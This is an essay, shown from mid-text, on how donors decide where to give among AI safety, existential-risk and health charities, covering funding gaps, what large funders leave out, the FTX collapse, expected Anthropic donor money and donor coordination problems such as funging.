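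- The Centre for the Governance of AI, which left FHI to become a separate organisation in 2021, had about $3.5 million and expected this to last two to three years, or less if it grew faster. It was not actively asking for donations.
- Among the health charities, Deworm the World wanted a three-year runway for the stability of its work and partnerships, and the Against Malaria Foundation could not begin negotiating with a country until it was confident that it could pay for the nets.

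The last of these is the strongest reply. If an organisation must show it has money before it can start work, a gift to its reserves has an effect as soon as it arrives, even though the organisation will not spend it for a year or two. The same is true of an institute that cannot advertise a post without full funding. A donor can ask what the organisation would do differently this year with six more months of reserves. If the answer is nothing, as GiveWell judged for Deworm the World, the donor can wait to give.

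Larks's final review, in 2021, was less useful for choosing among organisations. Many of those doing the best research were companies or already had strong funding for their plans, and others did not disclose enough. Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund instead, and wanted it to have more money than it strictly needed so that skilled researchers could count on it for a career, although Larks was sceptical of generous reserves at charities. Larks also warned readers about many conflicts of interest and did not present the choice as a recommendation.

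The reviews took a lot of work, and Larks later said it had never been clear how many people they helped. Gavin surveyed the field afterwards in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* but, unlike Larks, did not aim mainly to direct donations.

### What donors can learn from an appeal

Without such a review, most donors have to rely on what organisations tell them. Forethought, which studies how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI, asked for money in 2025 while it was hiring. Its director thought it might soon find more good applicants than it could afford, in which case additional donations would pay for more hires. Donors need this kind of information to apply the next-dollar rule. It is more useful than a total budget because it separates what new donations would fund from the work that existing funds already support.

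The appeal was less informative about how much good those researchers would do. When asked for a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Forethought replied that the impact of its work was hard to quantify. It described itself as a good bet with a high variance, and warned that its research topics might change, since it wanted largely unrestricted support. Donors could look at its past research and at endorsements from two grantmakers, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. They could learn about the organisation as a whole from this evidence, but much less about the last applicant it would hire, who is the person an extra donation pays for.

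Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, gave more financial detail in its appeal for 2026. In 2025 its conference venue, Lighthaven, cost about $3.6 million and earned about $3.2 million, leaving $400,000 for donors to cover. Its other projects cost about $1.7 million, and a deferred interest payment on the venue another $1 million. Without that payment, Lightcone expected to need about $2 million to continue its work through 2026. It aimed to raise $3 million, and expected to close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no reliable promises of more.

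Judging by these figures, the value of the next dollar at Lightcone does not fall smoothly. The money that takes it past $1.4 million may keep the whole organisation open, while a dollar given after it has raised $2.5 million adds to work that would continue anyway. The effect of a gift therefore depends on how much everyone else gives. Suppose a donor thinks others are equally likely to give any total between $1 million and $2 million. A gift of $10,000 then has a 1% chance of taking Lightcone past $1.4 million. If the donor is almost sure that others will give $2 million, that chance is close to zero, and the donor has to judge the gift by what Lightcone would do with the extra money.

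Lightcone also estimated its past impact. It claimed around 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, for which it had built the website, and about 7% of the credit for a MIRI book. These estimates are unusually candid, but they divide the credit for finished projects and do not show what another $100,000 would add. It is also uncertain whether the projects did good. Lightcone guessed that the attention *AI 2027* received had been good for the world, but admitted that this was "certainly not obvious". A donor who thinks the scenario did harm would count around 30% of that harm against Lightcone.

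### Whether anyone can make these estimates

Critics of the next-dollar rule can point out that nobody knows how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation. Even for health charities, GiveWell in 2014 called its cost-effectiveness analyses non-robust and thought reasonable people could reach very different conclusions about which charity did the most good per dollar. Existential-risk research has much less evidence to work from, so a donor's estimates for two institutes may reflect only which one wrote the better appeal.

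The usual reply is that donors who follow the gap-and-crunch rule rely on the same estimates without stating them. In the invented case, a donor who gives $50,000 to A because its gap is larger acts as if B's next $1,000 were worth no more than 5 units. If the best available estimate is 12, the donor needs a reason to think that estimate is more than 2.4 times too high. The size of the gap also depends on an estimate, since a director has to decide which uses of money are worth including. GiveWell started with what each charity believed it could use, then made its own judgement of each use. A donor who compares the charities' totals directly leaves that judgement to the people asking for the money.

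Supporters of the gap-and-crunch rule could answer that treating organisations as equally good is the honest approach when donors don't know which is better, and that a made-up number is worse than none. This is a fair defence of giving to an organisation that is about to lose its team, but not of giving to the one with the larger funding gap, which may be in no danger.

A rough estimate can be enough to choose between organisations that differ widely. If the donor's best guess is that one organisation would do ten times as much with the next $50,000 as another, the choice is still right even if the guess is off by a factor of five. A large donor can also use the estimates to decide when to stop giving to the better organisation.

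## The case for funding what the largest funders leave out, and how long such gaps last

Under the third rule, here called the fill-what-is-left rule, smaller donors should fund what the largest funder cannot or will not pay for. If one foundation supplies most of a field's money and declines certain kinds of work, good projects of those kinds will probably be underfunded. Like the other two rules, this one depends on diminishing returns. But a donor who cannot estimate what the next dollar would do at every organisation may still be able to follow it, because a funder's policies and habits are often easier to learn than the value of an institute's research.

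### Benjamin Todd's argument in 2024

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a detailed case for funding what the largest funders leave out in 2024, after serving as an evaluator in a grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He estimated that Good Ventures gave more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have experiences, and organisations associated with the LessWrong community, such as Lightcone and MIRI.

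Other work went short for different reasons:

- As a foundation, Good Ventures could not contribute to political campaigns.
- Many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20, did not want to look as if an American organisation influenced them.
- Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, had judged some work not good enough, including most "agent foundations" research, which studies goal-directed systems mathematically. It also thought nuclear security less cost-effective on average than work on AI.
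- It was probably giving too little to technical research because it had struggled to hire people who could assess it.

Todd guessed that the organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He thought they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did in the grant round. If he was right, a donor who funded the best of those that just missed the bar would do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures did with its marginal grants. This was one evaluator's impression, and he offered no calculation for it. The round gave out more than $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but he still saw gaps. For example, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

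Todd also thought that a large foundation with too few staff could easily miss individuals, new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and anyone who needed an answer quickly. Smaller donors could find these early and refer the successful ones to Open Philanthropy. When the foundation did fund an organisation, it often supplied 80% of the money, so another donor could make the organisation less dependent on it. Todd was unsure, but he expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years. One reader replied that the post had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned, to donate sooner.

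### How the funders have changed since

The latest edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), dated 1 November, estimates how much each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs an open grants platform.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
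| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders together | About $17 million | About $53 million |

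On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 54%, still over half the money, but the amount outside its control rises from about $157 million to about $850 million. A project that Coefficient Giving turns down in 2026 therefore has far more places to apply than it would have had when Todd wrote.

Most figures in the second column are expectations, and some are poorly supported. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, and its public lists showed only about $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, although they leave out some very large grants. Longview's figure comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation has published no list of its grants in this area. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The estimates have also changed a lot between editions. For example, Lightcone Commons first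 expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its opening round and now expects about $45 million.

Some of the gaps Todd described have narrowed. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, joined the investor Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and he is paying $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He also supports Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026. His money can now reach groups that Good Ventures stopped supporting, because other people choose the grants. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, where many of the think tanks that avoided American money are based.

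Small and urgent requests have new funders too. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, and decides on its smallest ones in about five days. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, recorded only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had yet to publish any grants. Todd was broadly right that more money would come, but not all of it came from where he expected. The new donor he named, Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund this seems not to have materialised.

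### Whether the large funder had a good reason

The obvious objection is that the largest funder employs specialists, and if they decline a project, perhaps nobody should fund it. In 2021 a critic of small donations asked anyone considering an organisation in this field why they think it is a good idea if Open Philanthropy doesn't fund it, and why it needs more money if Open Philanthropy does.

The first question matters only if somebody examined the project. Suppose 100 projects appeal to a donor and 50 of them are actually good. A funder examines them all and approves 40 of the good ones and 10 of the others. Only 10 of the 50 rejected projects are good, so a donor who picks one of them at random has a 20% chance of choosing well. If the funder instead excludes the whole category for legal reasons without examining it, the donor's chance is still 50%.

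The case for funding therefore varies greatly across Todd's categories. Neither the rule against funding political campaigns nor a shortage of staff to read applications is evidence about whether the unfunded work is worthwhile. Agent foundations research is a harder case because Open Philanthropy had considered much of it and thought it fell short. Todd accepted that the foundation could have been wrong to reject some of this work, but a donor needs a specific reason to think it was.

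Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures gives, because Good Ventures is not well placed to fund them. The objection doesn't apply to these recommendations, since specialists have examined the work and endorsed it. But the estimate comes from an adviser that is recruiting donors who give more than $250,000 a year and who cannot easily check it.

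### Whether small gifts add anything

The critic's second question is about organisations that already have a large funder. Todd had already addressed it in a 2021 article defending small donors, using the Center for Human-Compatible AI as an example. If a donor gives the Center $1,000, either its budget grows by $1,000, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and spends that money elsewhere. In the first case, the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy. In the second, it pays for whatever the foundation funds next. Either way, the donor does roughly as well as a foundation with a professional staff.

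One reader of Todd's article doubted both halves of its example. A research institute may already have hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, so more money would achieve very little. Open Philanthropy was also giving away less than 2% of its endowment each year, so the $1,000 it saved might sit unused for a long time. Someone defending the example replied that an organisation can nearly always make some use of 1% more money, and that returns decline gradually across a field spending about $400 million a year. The critic agreed about global health, where a large programme can always buy more of the same, but expected returns to fall much more steeply where most of the money goes on salaries.

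Later evidence partly supports each side. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, reports that its technical AI safety team tripled its headcount in about a year and that its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. He says that, by the team's own estimate, the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, returns were not falling steeply at $40 million. But this also means that the foundation had more money than its staff could grant, so saving it another $1,000 would not have led to another grant that year, whereas a gift to an organisation it had never examined would have added to what the field could do. This favours funding what the foundation leaves out over topping up its existing grantees.

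But Open Philanthropy sometimes limited its grants for reasons unrelated to an organisation's quality, such as not wanting it to depend too heavily on the foundation. Another reader of Todd's article pointed out that topping up such an organisation could do more good than the foundation's last dollar elsewhere. Whether the foundation would then reduce its own grant depends on how the two donors respond to each other.

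The belief that rich donors were already funding everything also did some harm. The head of a small organisation told Todd that talk of abundant money had made fundraising harder, because prospective donors assumed their money wasn't needed. In his view, more or less the only fully funded organisations were those that Open Philanthropy supported. Todd encouraged people giving $200,000 to $2 million a year to specialise in one area and spend a day or two each month investigating it. That much time isn't sensible for someone giving $500, who would do better to rely on the judgement of a person who has done the research.

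### Research and political advocacy

In 2026 a writer on the EA Forum who was setting up an advisory service for donors argued that the largest remaining funding gap was in politics. Research charities were well funded. Redwood Research had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, and MATS, which runs research fellowships, nearly $40 million. The biggest American advocacy group for AI safety that could legally lobby without limit spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the federal government.

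American tax law explains part of the difference. Donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), but the charity may do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. By the writer's calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to an ordinary charity gets no deduction on the first $25,000 and saves 35% of the other $975,000, or $341,250. For the same personal cost, the donor could give about $659,000 to a lobbying group. The lobbying group therefore needs to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

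The essay did not show that another $659,000 would change any law. It compared two totals, and the companies' total covers everything they want from government. One reader listed several policy grants of over $1 million that the essay had missed, though these too went to ordinary charities. Another thought the real divide was between research and advocacy, since charities that campaign were also short of money, with the possible exception of MIRI. The writer largely agreed.

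Advocacy groups may also lack money because donors doubt them. A defender of the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying group that has closed, blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, but admitted that hiring mistakes had contributed. There is good evidence that advocacy groups are short of money when foundations cannot legally fund them or prefer not to be associated with them. It is much less certain what a donation to any particular group would achieve. The advocacy organisation ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most donors could not have helped it.

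### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

Before funding work that is short of money, a donor also needs to know whether another donor is about to pay for it. Other donors can be slow to fill a gap even after a public warning, as they were in nuclear security. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave that field after a final three-year programme of about $30 million.

The MacArthur Foundation had been giving about $15 million of the roughly $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear issues, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). But Longview Philanthropy was starting a programme of around $10 million a year, and MacArthur would keep giving about $10 million a year until 2023. Toma therefore expected total funding to change little at first, then fall short by about $5 million a year. This shortage was smaller and later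 than the news in 2021 that a third of the money was leaving would have suggested.

Toma nevertheless considered the total misleading. MacArthur had supported some organisations with few other major funders, and its grants were large, flexible and multi-year. Toma was very confident that its departure would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) followed ten core organisations that had shared $12.8 million in the foundation's final programme. Nearly half had found some replacement money by the end, though this could mean any amount. Most were worried about whether they could continue to work as they had, and a couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis. A few grantees in another part of the programme had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently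 joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These findings are unflattering even though the foundation published the evaluation itself and grantees may have been polite about it.

In April 2025, nearly four years after the announcement, Carnegie Corporation of New York and several other donors set up a joint fund of $10.2 million for two years. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* lists Longview among them. The fund provides about $5 million a year, the size of the shortfall Toma had predicted, but some of that may be money Longview would have given anyway. The fund also paid for particular projects. Carnegie's published list includes $650,000 for New America to study what happens after deterrence fails and $385,000 for a University of Pennsylvania centre to study confidence-building measures. Such grants would be of limited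 help to an institute that had used MacArthur's money for rent and permanent staff. Open Nuclear Network still saw an urgent need for new investment in arms control.

MacArthur's reason for leaving matters to donors who fund what large funders leave out. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, MacArthur's board saw significant evidence that the grantees had made a difference, but "no longer a line of sight" to its goal of eliminating stockpiles of weapons-usable material by 2025. The lack of a clear path to such an ambitious goal is little evidence about whether $100,000 for a good arms-control researcher is worthwhile. Some experts thought, more harshly, that MacArthur had left because the field had achieved too little for the money.

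Very small donors could do almost nothing about a gap of this size. Researchers at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, considered whether a fund that invests money for later use should respond to it. They concluded that a grant of $1,500 to $2,000 to an organisation working on nuclear risk would be mostly symbolic. The fund did help pay for Toma's report.

### The collapse of FTX

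When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a funding gap that had seemed to be closing reopened within days. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had intended to give away most of his fortune. In 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes favoured by effective altruists, and a reader put Bankman-Fried's share at $24 billion. The critic who doubted the value of small gifts had relied on the $46 billion total, about half of which was lost in the collapse.

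The shortage afterwards was worse than if the money had never come. One participant in the field recalled that funding for AI safety had perhaps doubled and that many people had left their jobs to start organisations. When the money disappeared a few months later, funding fell to roughly its old level but many more people were applying, so grants were harder to get than before the increase. The participant wondered whether hundreds had made career choices they would regret, but had no figure. Some charities also faced demands to return grants.

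Two years later, Todd still thought that funding had not kept pace with the growth of AI safety. No new donor was obliged to replace FTX, and the organisations founded in 2022 still had to pay salaries.

### The expected money from Anthropic

The next large change in funding will probably be an increase. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, according to an Associated Press report that KSL carried in November 2026. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares.

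Nobody knows how much of this will go to existential risk. A tenth of the founders' $112 billion, spread over ten years, would provide about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving planned to allocate to catastrophic risks in 2026. But the pledges are not legally binding, their value changes with the share price, and the same report describes hopes that the money will go to global health, poverty and animal welfare. One founder was about to give to a children's savings programme.

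The money may also take a while to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he thought the urgency around AI might lead these donors to give faster. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money well is hard.

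This money differs from FTX's because it comes from legitimately earned shares. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project at SecureBio, told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that nobody would claw back such gifts even if the AI industry crashed. A charity could lose grants it was hoping for but would keep what it had already received. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is likely to attract some of these donors.

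The new wealth will leave gaps of its own. In *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Transformer considered it reasonable to suspect that little would reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. People who work at an AI company may not want to fund campaigns against it, and many presumably disagree with those campaigns. The money could also compromise the independence of organisations that check AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's own policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, yet Transformer notes that its employees could become a major source of donations to such groups. A gift from a donor with no AI shares could therefore be worth more to a reviewer than its size suggests.

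### Giving before the money arrives

If a field is about to become much richer, gifts made beforehand may do more good than later ones. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. If a donor with $200,000 gives it all this year instead of half each year, this year's budget rises by about 9% and next year's falls by about 1%. If the good done each year grows with the logarithm of the charity's spending, the gain this year is almost nine times the loss next year.

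In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman gives another reason for donating soon, which is that organisations take time to grow. Money that lets one hire a good manager this year may allow it to use much larger gifts well later. He also regrets not having supported 80,000 Hours more before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He and his wife had been giving away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%.

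His argument assumes the charity must spend each year's income that year. If it can move money between years, the advantage shrinks. In the table below, others still give $1 million this year and $10 million next year unless stated otherwise, and the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to the year's spending.

| The charity's position | Spending this year | Spending next year | Value of a dollar now compared with one next year |
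|---|---|---|---|
| No reserves and no loan | $1 million | $10 million | 10 times |
| Spends $4 million of reserves now | $5 million | $10 million | 2 times |
| Spends $9 million of reserves now | $10 million | $10 million | The same |
| Borrows $4.5 million against next year's gifts | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | The same |
| The expected $10 million turns out to be $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | The same |

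An early gift also loses its advantage if the charity saves it until next year, when the charity has plenty of money.

Few charities could borrow $4.5 million against pledges that donors may not keep. But a large foundation can do something similar for a whole field by spending more of its endowment now and less once other donors arrive. Coefficient Giving seems to be doing this to some extent. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected money, and Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's spending on these risks to more than double this year. Each grant it brings forward makes early giving by other donors less valuable, but only for organisations that it is willing to fund.

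Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, that it might take years to list, or that its employees might want to fund other things. His argument for giving early holds even if the extra money is quite uncertain. If the charity has no reserves and the extra money has an even chance of coming, a dollar now is worth about 1.8 times a dollar next year. If the chance is only one in ten, a dollar now is worth about 1.1 times as much, and a donor who could earn 10% by investing the money for a year would gain nothing by giving early. Anthropic had listed by November 2026, at five times the valuation Kaufman had used and earlier than June 2027, the date a prediction market had suggested when he wrote. It was still unknown what the employees would fund.

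The same calculation favours waiting when funding is about to fall. A donor who, early in 2022, had foreseen FTX's collapse should have saved, because a dollar was worth much more to charities afterwards. Charities that hired staff because of FTX's promises took a risk, and a charity takes the same risk if it uses an early gift to hire people it can afford only if Anthropic's staff donate.

The case for hurrying also applies only to organisations that the new donors are likely to support. If Anthropic's employees give PauseAI nothing, its budget next year may be much like this year's, and a donor who favours it has no reason to rush. Its funding gap is also likely to last longer, so it will probably still need donors in 2028.

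## Whether one donor's gift cancels another's

Todd's defence of small donors did not settle how much less Open Philanthropy would give to an organisation if someone else gave more. Donors call this effect *funging*. When one donor's gift causes another to give less to the same organisation, part of the gift in effect goes to whatever the second donor funds with the money it saves. Much of the public argument about funging took place between 2014 and 2016, when GiveWell was advising both the public and Good Ventures on the same few health charities. The same logic applies to existential-risk organisations, although their largest funders behave somewhat differently.

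### The giver's dilemma

Holden Karnofsky described the problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will fill it, she does best to give her money elsewhere, and vice versa. Neither has a reason to be honest about their plans, and each has a reason to wait for the other to give.

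In a hypothetical case, Alice and Bob each have $100,000 to give, and the organisation they both like best has a funding gap of $100,000. Both think each $1,000 given there does 10 units of good until the gap is filled, and none after that. Their second choices differ, and each donor values their own at 6 units per $1,000 and the other's at 2.

| What they do | Total good by Alice's estimate | Total good by Bob's estimate |
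|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap, Bob funds his second choice | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Bob fills the gap, Alice funds her second choice | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Both give everything to the favourite | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both wait, then fund their second choices | 800 | 800 |
| Each pays half the gap and gives the rest to their second choice | 1,400 | 1,400 |

When Alice fills the gap, her money does 1,000 units of good. Bob's gift to his second choice adds 600 by his estimate but only 200 by hers. Both therefore want the favourite to get its money, but each wants the other to pay. For each $1,000 of the gap that Alice pays instead of Bob, her second choice gets $1,000 less and his gets $1,000 more, so the total good falls by 4 units by her estimate and rises by 4 by his.

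Karnofsky's ideal was for the two to be honest and pay half each. Splitting the gap does no more good in total than letting one of them pay, since the two scores add up to 2,800 either way. But donors who expect a fair division can reveal their plans without losing by it. The agreement is also stable if both give at the same time. If Alice held back $1,000 of her share, she would gain 6 units at her second choice and lose 10 at the favourite. But if she knows that Bob will come back in January and pay whatever is missing, she loses nothing by holding back.

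Waiting can leave both donors worse off. As Effective Altruism Concepts describes, each might give to their second choice straight away, assuming the other will cover the favourite, which then gets nothing. In the example, both then score 800, less than the 1,200 either would have scored by filling the favourite's whole gap. If they cannot talk and each fills the gap with a probability of 40%, the only shared probability at which neither gains by changing plans, the favourite goes unfunded 36% of the time. Each then scores 1,120 on average, still less than the 1,200 from always filling the gap alone.

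The conflict disappears if Alice and Bob have the same second choice. Each then scores 1,600 no matter which of them fills the gap, and they need to talk only to make sure one of them does. Michelle Hutchinson made a similar point in a comment on Karnofsky's post. She thought an even split was ideal only for donors who trusted their own judgement over each other's. Otherwise they could pool what they knew, agree on the next best organisation, and each fund a different one. She admitted that this assumed similar values.

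Partial agreement also helps. If each valued the other's second choice at 5 units instead of 2, the donor who paid for everything would score 1,500 and the other 1,600, a difference that hardly justifies waiting a month. The harm funging does to a donor therefore depends both on how much of the gift the other donor offsets and on what that other donor does with the money saved.

### GiveWell's decisions in 2014

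GiveWell faced this problem in practice each December, when individuals do most of their giving. In 2014 Good Ventures was giving slightly more to the top charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors over the year. If Good Ventures had waited until January and then brought every charity exactly up to its target, an individual's choice between the charities would have made almost no difference, because Good Ventures would have adjusted its own grants to cancel it. So GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to announce the grants before the giving season.

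For the same reason, GiveWell decided not to publish frequent updates on how much each charity had raised. It would post a notice only when a charity seemed sure to reach its maximum, the amount beyond which GiveWell expected sharply diminishing returns. Donors could then avoid giving a charity more than its maximum, but they could not offset each other's gifts from week to week.

The hardest case concerned the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports treatment for parasitic worms. A donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell put SCI's maximum at $6.3 million. The donor relied on the same analysis but favoured SCI more strongly and preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the donor's gift towards its own maximum, it would direct $1 million less to SCI, which would end up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing and given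 after everyone else, SCI would have received about $7.3 million.

GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, and the donor accepted this as fair. Half the gift therefore added to SCI's income, and the other half replaced money that GiveWell would otherwise have sent there.

A reader, David Barry, suggested giving more weight to whoever was moving more money. GiveWell expected to move $3.3 million to SCI, so a weighted average of the two totals would have given a target of about $6.53 million, and the donor's $1 million would have added only about $230,000. Barry also tried averaging the two sides' preferred maximums, which produced $6.77 million. But he noticed that a donor who put the maximum at $25 million could raise the target by $4.35 million with the same gift. GiveWell's midpoint avoids this problem because it depends on the size of the gift, not on how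 much the donor says SCI should have.

Later that month GiveWell had to decide how to allocate money that donors had given it to pass on to the top charities. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma" – part II* (2014) gives the example of a donor, Barbara, who gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation early in December. If the foundation later reaches its maximum and GiveWell sends the money it holds to other charities, Barbara's gift has in effect gone to them. If GiveWell keeps to its announced allocation, her gift raises the foundation's total by the full $10,000, but GiveWell knowingly gives money where it will do less good.

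GiveWell tentatively chose to keep to its maximums and offer the SCI terms to anyone who disagreed with those maximums. If a donor wrote in and could verify a gift, GiveWell would raise the maximum by half the size of the gift. GiveWell was reluctant to offset gifts from people who simply preferred a different charity, but much less reluctant when a charity had all the money it could use.

The five long-standing donors whom GiveWell consulted were not particularly worried about losing control over where their money went. One pointed out that all gifts are fungible in the end, since a charity that gets too much this year will probably get less next year. However, a reader of the post said the policy made him more likely to wait to give until after the giving season. GiveWell expected some donors, but not many, to wait or conceal their gifts.

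### Funging, matching and splitting

By late 2015 the top charities had much more room for funding, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules for choosing the amount. Under funging, Good Ventures would wait and fill whatever gaps individual donors left. Under matching, it would give a dollar for every dollar from individual donors. Under splitting, it would commit in advance to giving a fair share of each gap, whatever anyone else did.

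Karnofsky discussed these rules with an economist in May 2016. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016) adds a compromise in which Good Ventures pays half the gap, waits to see what individuals give, and then covers part of the remainder. Good Ventures might pay half of what is left, or just enough to bring total funding to 80% of the gap.

The table applies the rules to an invented charity with a gap of $10 million, to which individuals give $2 million.

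| Rule | Good Ventures gives | Charity receives | What another $1,000 from an individual adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $8 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Matching | $2 million | $4 million | $2,000 |
| Splitting, half each | $5 million | $7 million | $1,000 |
| Splitting, then half of the remaining gap | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | $500 |
| Splitting, then topping up to 80% | $6 million | $8 million | $0 |

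Only funging fills the gap, but it gives individuals no reason to contribute. Matching gives them the strongest reason but leaves the charity $6 million short, because Good Ventures gives least when others give least. If Good Ventures tops the charity up to 80%, an individual's gift doesn't increase the charity's total funding until individuals have together given $3 million. After that, each gift increases the total by its full amount.

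Ali expected funging to work for a couple of years, until donors realised their gifts made no difference. He said people in contribution experiments also take time to respond to changed incentives. Economists had not yet established whether people who know their gifts will be matched give half what they otherwise would.

He had not come across splitting before but thought it defensible. It needs no negotiation with thousands of people, and it gives them a definite sum to raise. The conversation also covered the *1/n rule*, under which each of *n* people who cannot communicate deals with 1/*n* of a shared problem. If 1,000 donors face a gap of $10 million, each gives $10,000. The rule works only if they agree on the size of the gap and the number of donors. If only 600 of the 1,000 give, the charity receives $6 million.

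This is fairly weak support for splitting. Ali knew of no research on GiveWell's kind of coordination problem and thought it would be worth studying. GiveWell also considered announcing a target for individual donors without saying how much Good Ventures would give, but thought this would conflict with its commitment to transparency.

GiveWell modified the rule for 2015. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for all of the most valuable needs, which came to $24.9 million, because it cared more about funding these than about other donors' incentives. The total would be the larger of that amount and half of everything GiveWell thought suitable for individuals, which was about $44.4 million. GiveWell chose 50% partly to avoid suspicion that it had based the share on a forecast of what individuals would give.

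### What counts as a fair share for a very large funder

GiveWell had two main reasons for leaving part of a funding gap open when Good Ventures could afford to fill it. If Good Ventures paid for everything, GiveWell would stop recommending the top charities to the public and would lose tens of millions of dollars a year, an amount it expected to grow. GiveWell also didn't want its advice to appeal only to people who didn't realise that their gifts changed nothing.

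Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 1*, objected that this policy left people to die so that other donors would have a reason to give, and he called the result "funding gap theater". GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a child for about $3,500. If Good Ventures filled the foundation's funding gap, individual donors could no longer save a life at that price, but leaving the gap open for them would mean that more children died.

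He also thought donors worried too much about crowding each other out. Donors who can't fund their first choice still give, and if they share a first choice, their second choices are probably similar too. He quoted Jeff Kaufman, who had made the same argument about jobs and donations. He concluded that Good Ventures should fund the charities fully unless it had a better use for the money, in which case it should give them nothing.

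In the example, Hoffman thought that Alice would value Bob's second choice at closer to 5 than to 2. GiveWell had some evidence to the contrary. In a comment that Hoffman quotes, Karnofsky reported that many donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with some of Good Ventures' other grants. They liked the top charities because the case for them was concrete and verifiable, and they did not want to support speculative projects indirectly. A donor who cares mainly about existential risk might have the opposite worry if a gift to an AI safety institute freed money for global health.

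In the third part of his series, Hoffman called splitting needlessly adversarial. He compared the two sides to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate. A good strategy in such a game is tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and retaliates only if the other player doesn't cooperate. Good Ventures could therefore start by funding the charities fully, then check through surveys and donation records whether other donors were taking advantage of it.

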